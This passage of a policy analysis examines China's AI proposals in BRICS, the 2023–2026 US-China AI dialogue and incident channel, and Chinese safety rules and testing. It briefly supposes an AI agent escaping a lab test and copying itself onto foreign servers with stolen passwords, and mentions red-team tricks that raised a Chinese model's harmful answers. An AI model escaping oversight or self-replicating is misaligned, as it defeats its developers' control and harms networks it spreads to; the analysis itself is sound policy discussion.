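A company that runs a model on its own servers can easily restrict a feature, for example by allowing only approved security firms to use the model to find flaws in software. It can't do that once it has released the weights, so it would have to either remove the ability beforehand, which is difficult to do reliably, or keep the model closed. If Beijing followed the commentary and also built the open-source zone, BRICS members would probably get good models but not China's best.

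This would be a reasonable compromise on safety, but an awkward one for Chinese diplomats. According to the same summary, China presented open source as an alternative to closed American models and criticised countries that use blacklists, closed ecosystems and technology curbs. If Beijing withheld its strongest models, Ethiopia or Egypt would have to take its word that the reason was safety and not commercial advantage. An independent evaluation of the kind Ramaphosa proposed could help. Beijing could more easily defend withholding a model that outside scientists had found dangerous, and partners could ask for any model found to be safe.

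His call for mandatory incident reports would be harder to apply to open models, because their developers usually cannot see misuse, while developers of closed models can see at least some of it. The duty to report would therefore have to cover the companies that host open models or build products on them.

### India's position

India has treated AI in BRICS mainly as a matter of development. According to India's World, India used its year as chair to steer the group away from divisive disputes and present it as practical and inclusive instead of anti-Western. India needed good relations with Iran, the Gulf states, Israel, Russia and the United States at the same time. A declaration that backed a Chinese-led organization or attacked American chip controls would have made that harder.

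Prime Minister Narendra Modi has asked for international AI rules on a narrower problem than the ones Xi usually raises. At the 2025 Rio summit, he called for global standards to verify the authenticity of digital content, so that people can identify its source, according to PMIndia's *PM's statement during the BRICS session*. Engineers could write a technical standard under which cameras and AI systems attach a coded record of origin to each picture and websites check it. Open-weight models are a problem for this plan too, because a user who controls the model can switch the record off.

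India also prefers a different kind of forum. According to CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration*, the declaration of India's AI summit sets out voluntary principles, and the United States and China both endorsed it. The Shanghai organization asks governments to sign a treaty and has attracted fewer governments. India and China both want poorer countries to have wider access to AI, but each wants to be the one that convenes those countries.

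*BRICS Summit 2026* (Dash, 2026) reports that on 13 September Modi warned, in Xi's presence, against the "weaponisation of technology and critical minerals". The warning about technology fits China's complaint about American export controls, but the warning about minerals could apply to China itself, which requires licences for exports of gallium and germanium. Modi named no country, so each leader present could take the warning as criticism of other countries.

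### China takes the chair in 2027

China will chair BRICS in 2027 and host its nineteenth summit, and the other leaders declared their full support in New Delhi. The chair usually has the first chance to propose wording, and India's influence on the 2026 AI paragraph shows how much this can matter. The foreign ministers expected China, as incoming chair, to host their September 2026 meeting alongside the UN General Assembly.

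Chinese state media have suggested that AI, the digital economy and green development will be the focus, according to the BRICS Information Sharing & Exchanging Platform. Xi has already promised one event for the year, a BRICS forum on trade in services.

As chair, China could ask the AI study group for a report, or invite South Africa to turn its proposal into a draft. It could also try again for an endorsement of the Shanghai organization. Any leaders' text will still need the consent of India and every other member, though China can build the open-source zone alone. When China last held the chair, in 2022, the leaders named several risks of AI, so they could do so again under China.

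Such promises may also become easier to track. In May the ministers welcomed progress on an online BRICS archive and looked forward to further discussions on opening it early. They also agreed to consider India's idea of taking stock of the group's existing memorandums.

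## AI talks between China and the United States, 2023 to November 2026

Xi discussed AI with President Trump at the White House eleven days after his second speech to the BRICS leaders in New Delhi. Their governments had talked about the subject on and off since November 2023. American and Chinese companies build the most capable models, so an agreement between the two countries could do more about severe risks than any BRICS declaration. The two governments have agreed in writing that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, and that they will hold a dialogue on AI and open a channel for AI incidents.

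### Woodside, Geneva and Lima

Xi and President Joe Biden met in Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023, two weeks after the Bletchley summit. The South China Morning Post had reported that they would pledge to keep AI out of autonomous weapons and nuclear command, but they announced none. According to the White House's summary, they affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI systems through talks between their governments. The Chinese summary recorded an agreement to set up a dialogue on AI but did not describe the dialogue's purpose.

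The first session took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Officials from the National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, and the head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side. The Americans raised the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese complained about American technology restrictions and called for the UN to be the main channel for governing AI. The two sides issued no joint statement. That August they spoke of a second round "at an appropriate time", but did not hold one before Biden left office.

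Biden met Xi for the last time as president in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024. According to both governments' summaries, the two leaders affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had already made that commitment, and in May a State Department official had publicly asked China and Russia to do the same. In September, about 60 governments at a conference on military AI in Seoul had endorsed a text that included human control over the use of nuclear weapons. China did not endorse it, but may have objected to another part of the text, which also covered many other issues.

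The Lima statement covers only the final decision to use nuclear weapons. Before a president makes that decision, sensors detect a launch, analysts judge whether it is real, and officers prepare options. Either country could use AI for all of these steps and still keep its promise. In 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that a satellite warning of American missiles was false. If software had been in his place and wrongly accepted the warning, the leaders in Moscow would still have controlled the decision, but they would have had only a few minutes to make it, using false information.

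Neither country can inspect the other's nuclear command systems to check whether it is keeping the promise. Both will probably keep it anyway, since few leaders would want to give a machine control over nuclear weapons.

### From Beijing to the White House, 2026

The talks restarted under Trump, when the two governments agreed on a dialogue about AI after he visited Beijing in May 2026. Officials who also handle trade then took on the practical work. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York on the weekend before Xi's state visit in September, and told reporters that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. *Bessent* (Sedensky, 2026), an Associated Press report, describes him as wanting the two leading AI powers to be more open with each other. Xinhua reported only that the two men had discussed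 AI issues.

The proposal did not cover export controls on chips, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). This omission probably made the proposal easier to discuss, because China had used part of the Geneva session to complain about such restrictions.

At the White House on 24 September, Xi said that the world's two largest AI powers had a responsibility to keep the technology under human control, according to Moneycontrol Hindi's *‘AI इंसानों के कंट्रोल में रहे’* (2026). Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

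The two governments nevertheless published almost identical sentences on AI within a day of each other. The American version is in the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The Chinese version is the seventh of eight points in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), published by the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of the People's Republic of China. In both, the governments establish a dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits, and agree to set up a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The Americans expected the next exchange "by" November and the Chinese "in" November.

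The two texts also used different names for the technology. The White House announced that both leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence", or SI, Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people in nearly every field, while the administration uses it for AI in general. Someone reading the American text literally might therefore think that the channel covered only accidents with the most advanced systems.

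American officials soon set limits on the dialogue. Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). The dialogue could be a step towards the global framework China has asked for since 2023, but the Trump administration wants to keep it between the two countries.

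A week after the announcement, Bessent said he still planned to propose a notification process and thought Beijing would agree (Brown, 2026, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*). So the two governments had probably agreed to have a channel before agreeing how it would work. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he also expected them to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release, which would go further than anything in the September texts. But the dialogue involves no commitment to slow AI development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026).

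### How an incident channel could work

According to Brown, Bessent told the news site Axios in an interview that the talks with He had covered uncontrolled AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) and non-state groups' use of AI for cyber or biological attacks. An uncontrolled agent could, for example, escape from a test at a company in Hangzhou and use stolen passwords to copy itself onto rented servers, some of them in Virginia.

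The channel connects governments, so a warning can be sent only after someone notices the problem and tells their own government. The company might see strange traffic in its logs, or a data centre in Virginia might find the intruder first. A company that hopes to fix the problem quietly may wait to report it.

Chinese officials would then have to decide whether the incident was serious enough to report. The American proposal referred to national security, but the White House did not define an incident in its fact sheet. Berkowitz (2026) adds in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear what sort of notice each side would give. Officials could have strong reasons to keep quiet, because a report might reveal how capable a Chinese model was or that a spy agency had been running it.

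A useful notice would include the model's identity, the servers it had reached, any known way to stop it and an assurance that its spread was an accident. Without that assurance, officials in Washington who found Chinese software spreading through American networks might well assume that Beijing had sent it. Bessent has similarly described the purpose of the dialogue as preventing "a misunderstanding between our two systems".

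Officials in Washington might not answer, or might not believe the message. When an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Chinese defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, although the two militaries had a line for such calls. Convincing the Americans would be even harder than reaching them, because a government that had deliberately launched a cyberattack might also call it an accident. Technical evidence that the Americans could check for themselves would help more than a promise.

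Each government would then act on its own territory. Beijing could order the company to shut the agent down, while Washington could warn hospitals and power companies and ask hosting firms to cut off the infected servers. The two could later compare findings on the cause. Neither has said publicly whether a notice would oblige the recipient to act, how quickly it must arrive, or whether either government may pass it on to a third country whose servers the agent has reached.

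States have agreed on such details before. In 1986, the Soviet Union did not disclose the Chernobyl accident until Swedish instruments detected the radiation. Within five months of the accident, governments adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents. It defines which releases a country must report and lists the information to include, such as the time, place and nature of the accident. China and the United States are both parties. An AI channel would need clear rules even more, because instruments abroad would not detect an accident inside a Chinese or American AI laboratory.

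The channel would also be slow, because officials may need hours to agree on a message and an agent can copy itself in minutes. The channel would therefore do more to limit the damage and prevent mistaken retaliation than to stop the accident.

Either country could warn the other. In the Axios interview, Bessent said that Kimi, a Chinese model, had sent sensitive Chinese data to the American company Anthropic. In such a case, the Americans may know about a Chinese accident before Beijing does. Bessent thought such incidents had made Chinese officials realise how powerful their own open models were. This is an American official's interpretation, but if correct, it would help explain why China accepted the idea within a week.

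### Shenzhen, November 2026

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, during the APEC leaders' meeting in Shenzhen. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres. Three accounts of their discussion of AI are public, and they agree on less than the headlines suggested.

| Whose account | On guardrails | On human control | Form |
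|---|---|---|---|
| Trump | The two countries need some, with no details | Nothing reported | Spoken remarks |
| China | Nothing | Xi said the two countries should keep AI always under human control | Written summary by Xinhua |
| Bessent | Unspecified safeguards for military use | Both leaders agreed that humans must be involved in military decisions | Television interview the next day |

Reports differ on Trump's wording. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) quotes him as saying that the leaders agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails". BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) gives the phrase as "minimum guardrails", and adds that the leaders discussed superintelligence without defining it. "Minimum" suggests that there will be few rules, but not that both countries will follow them, as "joint" does.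 Either phrase is a change from September, when Trump was reluctant to add any guardrails.

On the same day, Trump told APEC leaders that the United States opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). He can oppose global regulation and still agree to rules with China, since two countries can accept a rule without asking others to follow it.

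The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI, which is a request from Xi. He says the two countries "should" strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. Xinhua reports no reply from Trump, although it does report an agreement to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole. EconoTimes quotes Xi as saying "security risks", probably a different translation of *anquan*.

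Bessent went much further than either president. He told CNBC that both leaders had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne. He then said AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", and later that no "major military operation" should begin without a human involved.

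These are different promises. Some warships already carry guns that fire automatically at incoming missiles, because no sailor could react in time. A rule about "any" military decision would forbid them, but a rule about major operations would not. The leaders more likely meant the second version, if they discussed the point in any detail. "Involved" is also weaker than "control", because an officer who approves a hundred targets in a minute is involved but has hardly decided anything.

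Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) that the military understanding appeared in no written statement after the talks. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted nine days after the meeting that neither side had explained how it would work. The public therefore knows of it mainly on Bessent's word. He had a reason to make the trip sound successful, and in the same interview he called the understanding one of the trip's major achievements. China may also accept the principle without wanting to announce it as a deal with Washington. The Lima statement of 2024 is narrower but much better evidence of a shared commitment, because both governments put it in writing.

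### What China tells Washington and what it tells BRICS

Xi talks about the dangers of AI more with American presidents than with BRICS. In the published text of his speech in New Delhi on 13 September, he offered help with building and using AI but did not mention human control. Eleven days later in Washington, human control was his main point on AI, and he repeated it in Shenzhen.

The difference is partly due to what each country has and needs. Ethiopia has no frontier laboratory to keep under control, but it needs computing equipment and trained engineers. The United States has such laboratories and is unlikely to want a Chinese training course. Xi had also called for human control before a mixed audience in Shanghai in July, so he doesn't raise the subject only with Washington.

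The two messages conflict over who is responsible. China said in its 2023 initiative that all states have equal rights in AI, whatever their size, but at the White House Xi spoke of a special responsibility for the two largest AI powers. A small country could accept both if it believes that those who create a danger should do the most to prevent it. But the second message also gives China a status that no other BRICS member has. Neither government's September text on AI mentions the UN or developing countries.

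The sentence on AI in the Shenzhen account also omits Xi's complaints about technology controls, although Washington had just tightened those controls. China may have wanted to protect the dialogue, or it may have raised chips in the discussion of trade, on which Xinhua reports only that the two sides should "address each other's concerns".

### Could the two powers reduce the risks alone?

One argument for a deal between China and the United States is that if an AI system escapes its developers' control during training, it will most likely happen in an American or a Chinese laboratory, and only the government there can order the company to stop. Each government also fears that if it slows down alone, the other will overtake it, and Trump has used that argument against slowing AI development. Only China can relieve his fear, by making a matching promise that Americans can check. Two governments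 can also negotiate faster than the eleven BRICS members, any one of which can block a text.

The history of nuclear weapons partly supports this. The Soviet Union and the United States limited their missiles in the 1970s without waiting for smaller powers. But other countries may reject rules that only a few have made. In 1963 Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere and invited others to join. France and China refused. China denounced the treaty as a fraud, exploded its first bomb the following year and went on testing above ground until 1980. Chinese diplomats have good reason to remember how such an agreement looks to a country that did not help write it.

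Outsiders could get around an AI deal more easily, by using Chinese open-weight models they have already downloaded. Bessent called such models "80%, 90% as powerful" as American ones and warned that people could import them anywhere. Other governments also have some control over the supply of computing power. The only maker of the most advanced chipmaking machines is in the Netherlands, and Taiwan manufactures most of the leading chips.

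Excluded states would also face disadvantages. If the two powers decided that the strongest open models were too dangerous to publish, they might prevent serious attacks, but a hospital in Addis Ababa could lose a tool and be unable to afford an alternative. The two governments might also find it convenient to ignore harms that fall mainly on others. For example, the agent from Hangzhou could disable servers in Brazil, and the September texts would not entitle Brazil to a warning.

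A deal between China and the United States could achieve most of what is possible against dangers that arise inside a laboratory or a military command, and it would make little sense to wait for the UN to agree first. Addressing misuse of models that anyone can already download also requires help from the governments of the countries where people host and use them. Beijing and Washington could start by warning third countries that an incident affects, which would require no global authority of the kind Kratsios opposes. George Chen of The Asia Group told the Associated Press that the notification mechanism "sets a precedent that other countries may follow".

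So far, the two powers have made little use of their advantage. In three years of contacts, they have published no common safety test for AI models and no limit on what companies may build. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs from the September summit, though analysts valued the new working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating. Bessent told CNBC that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American laboratories to keep their lead.

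Trump and Xi expect to hold their fourth meeting of the year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Brazil, India and South Africa belong to the G20, but Trump said in November 2025 that he would not invite South Africa. Stan reports that the United States has asked the G20 not to govern AI.

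## What has been carried out, and why China makes these proposals

By December 2026 China had opened an AI centre in Shanghai for business with BRICS countries and had trained small groups of foreign officials. The BRICS study group on AI had a chair and terms of reference, but BRICS still had no common safety standard, joint testing or system for reporting AI incidents. Inside China, companies face strict rules on what a chatbot may say but mostly voluntary guidance on severe risks. Observers usually attribute China's proposals to concern about AI's dangers, the wish to develop and sell AI, or a contest over who writes the rules. The results so far fit some of these motives better than others.

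### Promises and results

In the table below, "not done" means that a later text or speech shows the proposed item did not yet exist. "No evidence found" means only that searches of public sources did not find it. BRICS keeps no central archive, so officials may have held meetings or written papers that never appeared online.

| Commitment or proposal | Who made it | What outsiders can verify | Result by December 2026 |
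|---|---|---|---|
| AI study group starts work | Xi, August 2023 | Terms of reference, nominated chairs, updates to a council | Partly done |
| "Concrete outcomes" from the study group | BRICS leaders, July 2025 | No published paper | No evidence found |
| China-BRICS AI centre | Xi, October 2024 | Premises, a committee of companies, advice for exporters | Done |
| Other members join the centre | China's invitation, September 2024 | No list of members | No evidence found |
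| Ten workshops by the end of 2025 | Wang Yi, September 2024 | Several workshops, but no full count | Partly done |
| 200 training programmes and 5,000 training places | Li Qiang, July 2025, and Xi, July 2026 | Single courses of 20 to 30 people | Begun, with years left to run |
| Sharing of Chinese test methods | Wang Yi, September 2024 | No published exchange | No evidence found |
| Shared standards for AI safety | Xi, August 2023 | An agreement to cooperate on standards in general | Not done |
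| BRICS body to evaluate AI | Ramaphosa, September 2026 | No such body | Not done |
| Shared reports of AI risks and incidents | China's action plan, July 2025 | No BRICS system | Not done |

The last two results rest partly on President Ramaphosa's speech in New Delhi. He proposed an evaluation mechanism and mandatory incident reports, which suggests that BRICS did not already have them.

In a September 2025 media statement, BRICS ministers promised to carry out the Rio statement on AI (BRICS, 2025), and they repeated the promise in New Delhi eight months later. These promises show that the members still support the Rio statement, but not that they have acted on it.

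### The study group's slow start

Jiang traces the study group's mandate to declarations from the sixth and seventh meetings of the BRICS communications ministers. The ministers meet once a year and held their eleventh meeting in 2025, so those declarations date from 2020 and 2021. Xi was therefore reviving an existing plan when he announced the group in Johannesburg, which may be why the Chinese text of his speech refers to starting its "work".

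Thirteen months after his speech, officials were still discussing draft terms of reference for the AI group and three others, on next-generation communications, the internet in industry and electromagnetic radiation. In their BRICS declaration of September 2024, the communications ministers encouraged all four groups "to start work immediately". The AI group had barely begun a month later, when an article republished by Asia News Network credited its creation with having "formalized and strengthened" cooperation. Its terms of reference were not ready until 2025, when the ministers welcomed them in a declaration (BRICS, 2025).

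According to Jiang, the group's job is joint research on AI's key technologies, algorithms, standards and uses. Safety is not on that list, though research on standards could include it. Outlook Business reported that the host institute's council was still receiving updates from the AI group in August 2026. The group may have written papers for the council, but it does not seem to have published any.

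The host institute's work has been easier to track. Its Chinese branch ran a workshop on AI cooperation at a UN technology summit in 2025, according to AI for Good's *Global AI convergence in action*. The moderator came from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research body under China's industry ministry.

### A centre for exporters

China launched the China-BRICS centre on 19 July 2024 and opened its premises in Shanghai on 3 January 2025. Jiang reports that it also started an online platform for matching companies, transferring technology and training staff. The other members' communications ministers gave the Chinese initiative little encouragement. In September 2024 they said only that they "note" it, and they used the same verb for a Russian plan for an alliance of AI companies.

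The centre's best-documented work is for companies. In July 2025 it set up an Enterprise Committee and released a guide for AI companies that want to expand abroad, according to China Daily's *Key alliances launched to boost China-BRICS AI cooperation* (2025). It also introduced Navigator, an AI agent that advises companies on foreign markets and has a database of AI policies, trade-zone rules and taxes in more than 30 countries. Wei Liang, a vice-president of CAICT, said the guide would help direct "the global expansion of AI enterprises".

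Students from a BRICS summer school visited the centre in July 2026 and saw an exhibition hall of Chinese products, according to *Exploring AI Governance, Shaping the BRICS Future* (2026) by CGAIG, an AI governance body at Fudan University in Shanghai. An industry forum in Xiamen also listed the centre's "accomplishments" among six results, but its page on the events site b2match gives no details.

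Business advice can improve safety a little. A Chinese company that learns about Brazil's data law from Navigator is more likely to obey it, as China asked AI suppliers to do in its 2023 initiative. But buyers also need help checking the product, and the centre does not seem to have published anything for this.

China invited "all interested parties" from BRICS countries to join, but public sources do not show whether any other government did.

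### Courses and trainees

China's training courses are easier to verify because the organisers usually report them. In April 2026 the science ministry hosted a two-week AI course in Shanghai for 21 people from 12 developing countries, including Ethiopia and Indonesia, according to CGAIG (2026). The course in Xiamen before the Kazan summit had 30 participants.

To fill the 5,000 places it promised over five years, China would have to train 1,000 people a year, which means 33 to 48 courses of that size annually. China could manage that, and larger workshops or online teaching would reduce the number. But it does not seem to publish a running total, so outsiders cannot tell whether it is on schedule.

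Xi made another training promise in Kazan, this one on digital education in general. Pretoria News' *Xi Jinping unveils BRICS digital education plan with 10 learning centres* (2024) quotes him as promising ten learning centres in BRICS countries within five years, and training for 1,000 education administrators, teachers and students. No public count of the centres or trainees turned up either, but the five-year period runs until 2029.

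### Standards, tests and incident reports

Agonnoude, Glebov and Maslov (2026), in *Political and Legal Aspects of BRICS Cooperation*, describe the group's work on AI as "soft law", meaning non-binding declarations and codes. They recommend a digital platform for aligning standards and a faster way for members to recognise one another's certificates. For example, if Egypt accepted a Brazilian certificate, the certified product could enter the Egyptian market without a full second check. Both were still recommendations in 2026.

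The leaders did ask in New Delhi for "globally interoperable common rules and standards for supply chain security", according to SAnews' *BRICS to strengthen cooperation in ICTs* (2026), but that passage concerns information technology in general. Such rules might help find a hidden flaw in a chip or a program, but not a chatbot that explains how to make a poison.

China has made little progress on shared testing either. In 2026, its standards committee was only exploring mutual recognition of test results, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*.

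BRICS scientists have had other priorities. According to Asianet Newsable's *BRICS Science Academies Forum 2026 on AI for sustainable development* (2026), Anurag Agrawal of the Indian academy listed the areas of agreement after the members' science academies met in June 2026: shared computing, open data, technology sovereignty, efficient data centres, skills and AI resources in many languages. His list did not include safety testing.

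Brazil requires companies to report high-risk incidents, and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) praises China's binding rules on incident reporting and on labelling AI content. Inexperience therefore does not explain the lack of a shared incident system. A lack of trust is a more likely obstacle, because a government that tells ten others about a failure exposes its companies and perhaps its own agencies.

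### Safety rules inside China

Other governments have more reason to believe China's warnings about AI if China acts on them at home. Chinese regulators still focus mainly on information security and keeping politically sensitive material out of AI output, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026). They give less attention to catastrophic misuse or systems that escape human control.

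Chinese officials have written about those dangers mostly in non-binding documents, such as the AI Safety Governance Framework, which the cybersecurity standards committee published in September 2024. The revised version of September 2025, which includes circuit breakers and one-click control, focuses more on loss of control.

Legislators were also cautious when they added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025. The article commits the state to improving risk monitoring and safety oversight, but Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* says it creates no new duties for developers and interprets it as a policy signal.

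AI agents may be the first to face stricter standards. In March 2026, millions of people in China connected OpenClaw, an open-source program for building agents, to Chinese models so it could do everyday tasks for them. Cybersecurity authorities and senior officials reacted, and the standards committee made agent safety one of its six AI safety priorities for the year.

A Chinese technical report has since proposed eight standards for agents, six of them for the next year or two. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* finds that the report deals mainly with near-term problems such as data leaks and unauthorised use of tools. But the report also proposes limits on how far agents may act alone and ways for people to intervene, which would help prevent loss of control. China's ban on AI partners for minors shows that officials will restrict a popular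 kind of product when they consider the harm serious enough.

The China AI Safety and Development Association, China's counterpart to the British and American safety institutes, was founded in February 2025. That July it hosted the first plenary session on AI safety at the World AI Conference. The head of a major state-affiliated think tank warned there that people could misuse AI to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*. The association gives foreign experts a point of contact, but it has no known power to demand access to a model before release.

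### What Chinese developers test and publish

Chinese companies' published safety work has lagged behind the voluntary pledges that some of them signed in 2024.

The Future of Life Institute, an American organisation concerned with extreme risks, grades the leading AI developers on safety. In December 2025 it placed three Chinese companies, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, well behind Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The lower group also included two American companies, xAI and Meta. The institute found major gaps in the group's risk assessment disclosures, safety frameworks and whistleblower policies, though Z.ai had shared more than the other two Chinese companies.

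In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to DeepSeek, xAI and the French company Mistral, which came last. It concludes that inadequate safety is a global problem, not a regional one. DeepSeek's grade is therefore poor evidence that Chinese rules produce less careful companies than other countries' rules do, since Mistral comes from a region with stricter AI laws than the United States.

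A company that tests carefully in private can still score badly in such an index, because graders rely heavily on what companies publish. But unpublished tests are of little use to a ministry in Cairo that wants to buy a model.

*Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk*, a researcher's post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the problem is more serious than poor disclosure. It says that Chinese companies neither test new frontier models for dangerous capabilities before release nor follow published safety policies. It also calls American companies' precautions insufficient. This is one person's judgement, and outsiders can rarely prove that a company did not test a model privately.

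Chinese institutions, including state ones, test Chinese models for flaws and publish some of what they find. CAICT published a research report on AI safety in November 2025 and has since launched a new round of evaluations. It reported that when testers tried to trick one Chinese reasoning model, the rate of harmful answers rose by 200 per cent, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. CAICT identified the model only as a domestic one from 2025, so a foreign buyer cannot tell which product to avoid. Researchers at Peking University found that a short question about the distance between two paths in a tree could make DeepSeek's R1 model reason endlessly.

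Concordia AI, a consultancy, does similar work outside the government. It launched a new version of its risk monitoring platform in July 2026, and its *AI Safety in China* (2026) reports that several models had crossed a key threshold. As a consultancy, it cannot make a company hold back a model.

Asia Society found that leading Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as a legal obligation rather than a research priority. Several people it spoke to blamed American chip restrictions for leaving the laboratories with too little computing power for tests. This is plausible, since thorough tests of a powerful model need a lot of computing power. But publishing the results of the tests they already run would take very little more.

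### What each motive would lead China to do

China's motives are hard to prove, but they probably affect what it writes, what it pays for, whom it invites and what it requires at home.

| | If concern about AI's dangers were the main motive | If development and exports were | If a contest over rules were | The record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | Severe risks and specific safeguards | Growth, access and open source | Equal voice, the UN, opposition to blocs | All of these, but mostly growth and access in BRICS since 2024 |
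| Spending | Test centres and emergency contacts | Training, equipment and help for exporters | New institutions in China | Courses, business services and the Shanghai organization |
| Membership | The countries with the most capable models | As many customers as possible | Supporters, with few rivals | 38 founding members in Shanghai, few of them rivals, and separate talks with Washington |
| Domestic rules | Binding tests for dangerous capabilities | Few duties that slow companies down | Chinese standards for use abroad | Binding rules on content, voluntary guidance on severe risks |

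### Concern about AI's dangers

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment has argued since 2024 that China's leadership is taking severe risks more seriously. The best evidence is in documents that officials wrote mainly for a domestic audience, because the officials had little diplomatic reason to recommend one-click control to Chinese companies.

Some Chinese institutions go much further than Xi has in public. The World Internet Conference, an organisation close to China's internet regulator, has called for agreement on "uncontrollable risks that could threaten human survival and development". Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes the conference's proposals, including cross-border early warning, shared testing tools and emergency procedures for suspending dangerous experiments or withdrawing a model. If Xi had proposed these ideas to BRICS, concern about risk would be the simplest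 explanation of his speeches.

Chinese experts also take part in international work on AI safety. China nominated a member of the panel that advised on the 2026 International AI Safety Report (Bengio, 2026). In July 2026 Xue Lan of Tsinghua University and Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory joined Bengio at a forum in Shanghai on advanced AI and agents.

The talks with Washington also fit this explanation. A leader who feared an uncontrolled AI system would raise the matter with the other country most likely to build one, and Xi did so in September and November 2026.

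China's actions within BRICS fit much less well with a concern about severe risks. Xi said less to the members about the dangers of AI as models grew more capable. China has not announced a fund for testing in other countries, and safety is not among the Shanghai organization's three priorities. Chinese experts and some officials seem sincerely concerned about severe risks, but their concern has had limited influence on Chinese law and very little on what China offers other countries.

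Chinese law may emphasize content for a simpler reason. If Beijing fears political unrest most, strict control of chatbots is a response to AI risk. China's concern would then be sincere but different from that of most foreign safety researchers.

### Development and exports

In *Two Loops*, a paper for a commission of the US Congress, Luong (2026) explains how foreign users help Chinese AI companies. Most Chinese laboratories publish their models' weights and charge much less than their competitors. More people then adopt the models and build on them, which helps the laboratories improve them and attracts more users. By March 2026, developers had made more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Luong argues that this open system also lets Chinese laboratories stay near the frontier despite having less computing power.

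On this view, the BRICS open-source project that Xi announced in New Delhi would benefit Chinese developers even if members paid nothing for the models. Engineers in Brazil or Egypt would find faults in them, add languages and learn to work with Chinese software.

Chinese companies are also finding customers in BRICS countries. In April 2026 Brazil's science ministry and its federal data-processing service signed an agreement with China's iFlytek to develop AI for government, as reported in Forum Macao's *Brazil and China Strengthen AI Co-operation to Support State Capacity* (2026). That August President Lula announced a partnership with iFlytek and Huawei to expand Brazil's supercomputing and build Portuguese-language models, according to Forum Macao's *Brazil announces partnership with Chinese companies to develop artificial intelligence* (2026). The Chinese edition of Jiang's study adds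 that Longsys is investing 859 million yuan in memory-chip production in São Paulo.

These deals meet real needs. Jiang reports that only about 55 per cent of Ethiopia's people had electricity in 2022 and that a quarter of them use the internet. In BRICS Policy Center's *Opportunities and Challenges of BRICS Cooperation in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Jiang calls digital infrastructure a key area for cooperation. Chinese companies can profit from such projects while providing what their partners asked for. They also face competition in these markets, since Brazil works with Microsoft and IBM on AI training too.

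Commercial interest is a good explanation for the Shanghai centre, the training courses and the plan to match buyers with suppliers. But it doesn't explain why China wants a treaty or leaders' declarations, since Huawei can sell a supercomputer to Brazil without either. It also doesn't explain why China endorsed the Bletchley Park warning about catastrophic harm, which did little to promote Chinese products.

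### Who writes the rules

Some American analysts see the proposals as part of a struggle for power. The Center for a New American Security in Washington (CNAS, 2026) writes that the Communist Party treats advanced AI as essential to its military modernisation, political control, economic ambitions and global influence. George Chen's comparison of the Shanghai organization with Pax Silica also suggests a struggle for power.

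Chinese scholars describe a similar contest from the other side. Jiang and colleagues say BRICS countries need to gain influence over AI rules and escape "rule monopolies" held by developed countries. This is indirect evidence of what Beijing wants, because they are writing about BRICS as a whole. Their main examples are the European Union's laws and the G7's AI process, not American rules.

China is therefore competing with others besides the United States, and under Trump the American government does not want to write global AI rules. The rivalry with Washington is more about chips, markets and status. Asia Society heard at the 2026 Shanghai conference that export controls and American blacklists of Chinese companies had replaced tariffs as the main grievance.

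China's choice of partners and institutions fits a contest over rules, and so does its request for consensus, which would give it a veto.

But China has accepted other countries' texts when they suited it, such as the G20's AI principles in 2020 and the American resolution at the UN in 2024. It also has not proposed detailed rules for other countries to adopt.

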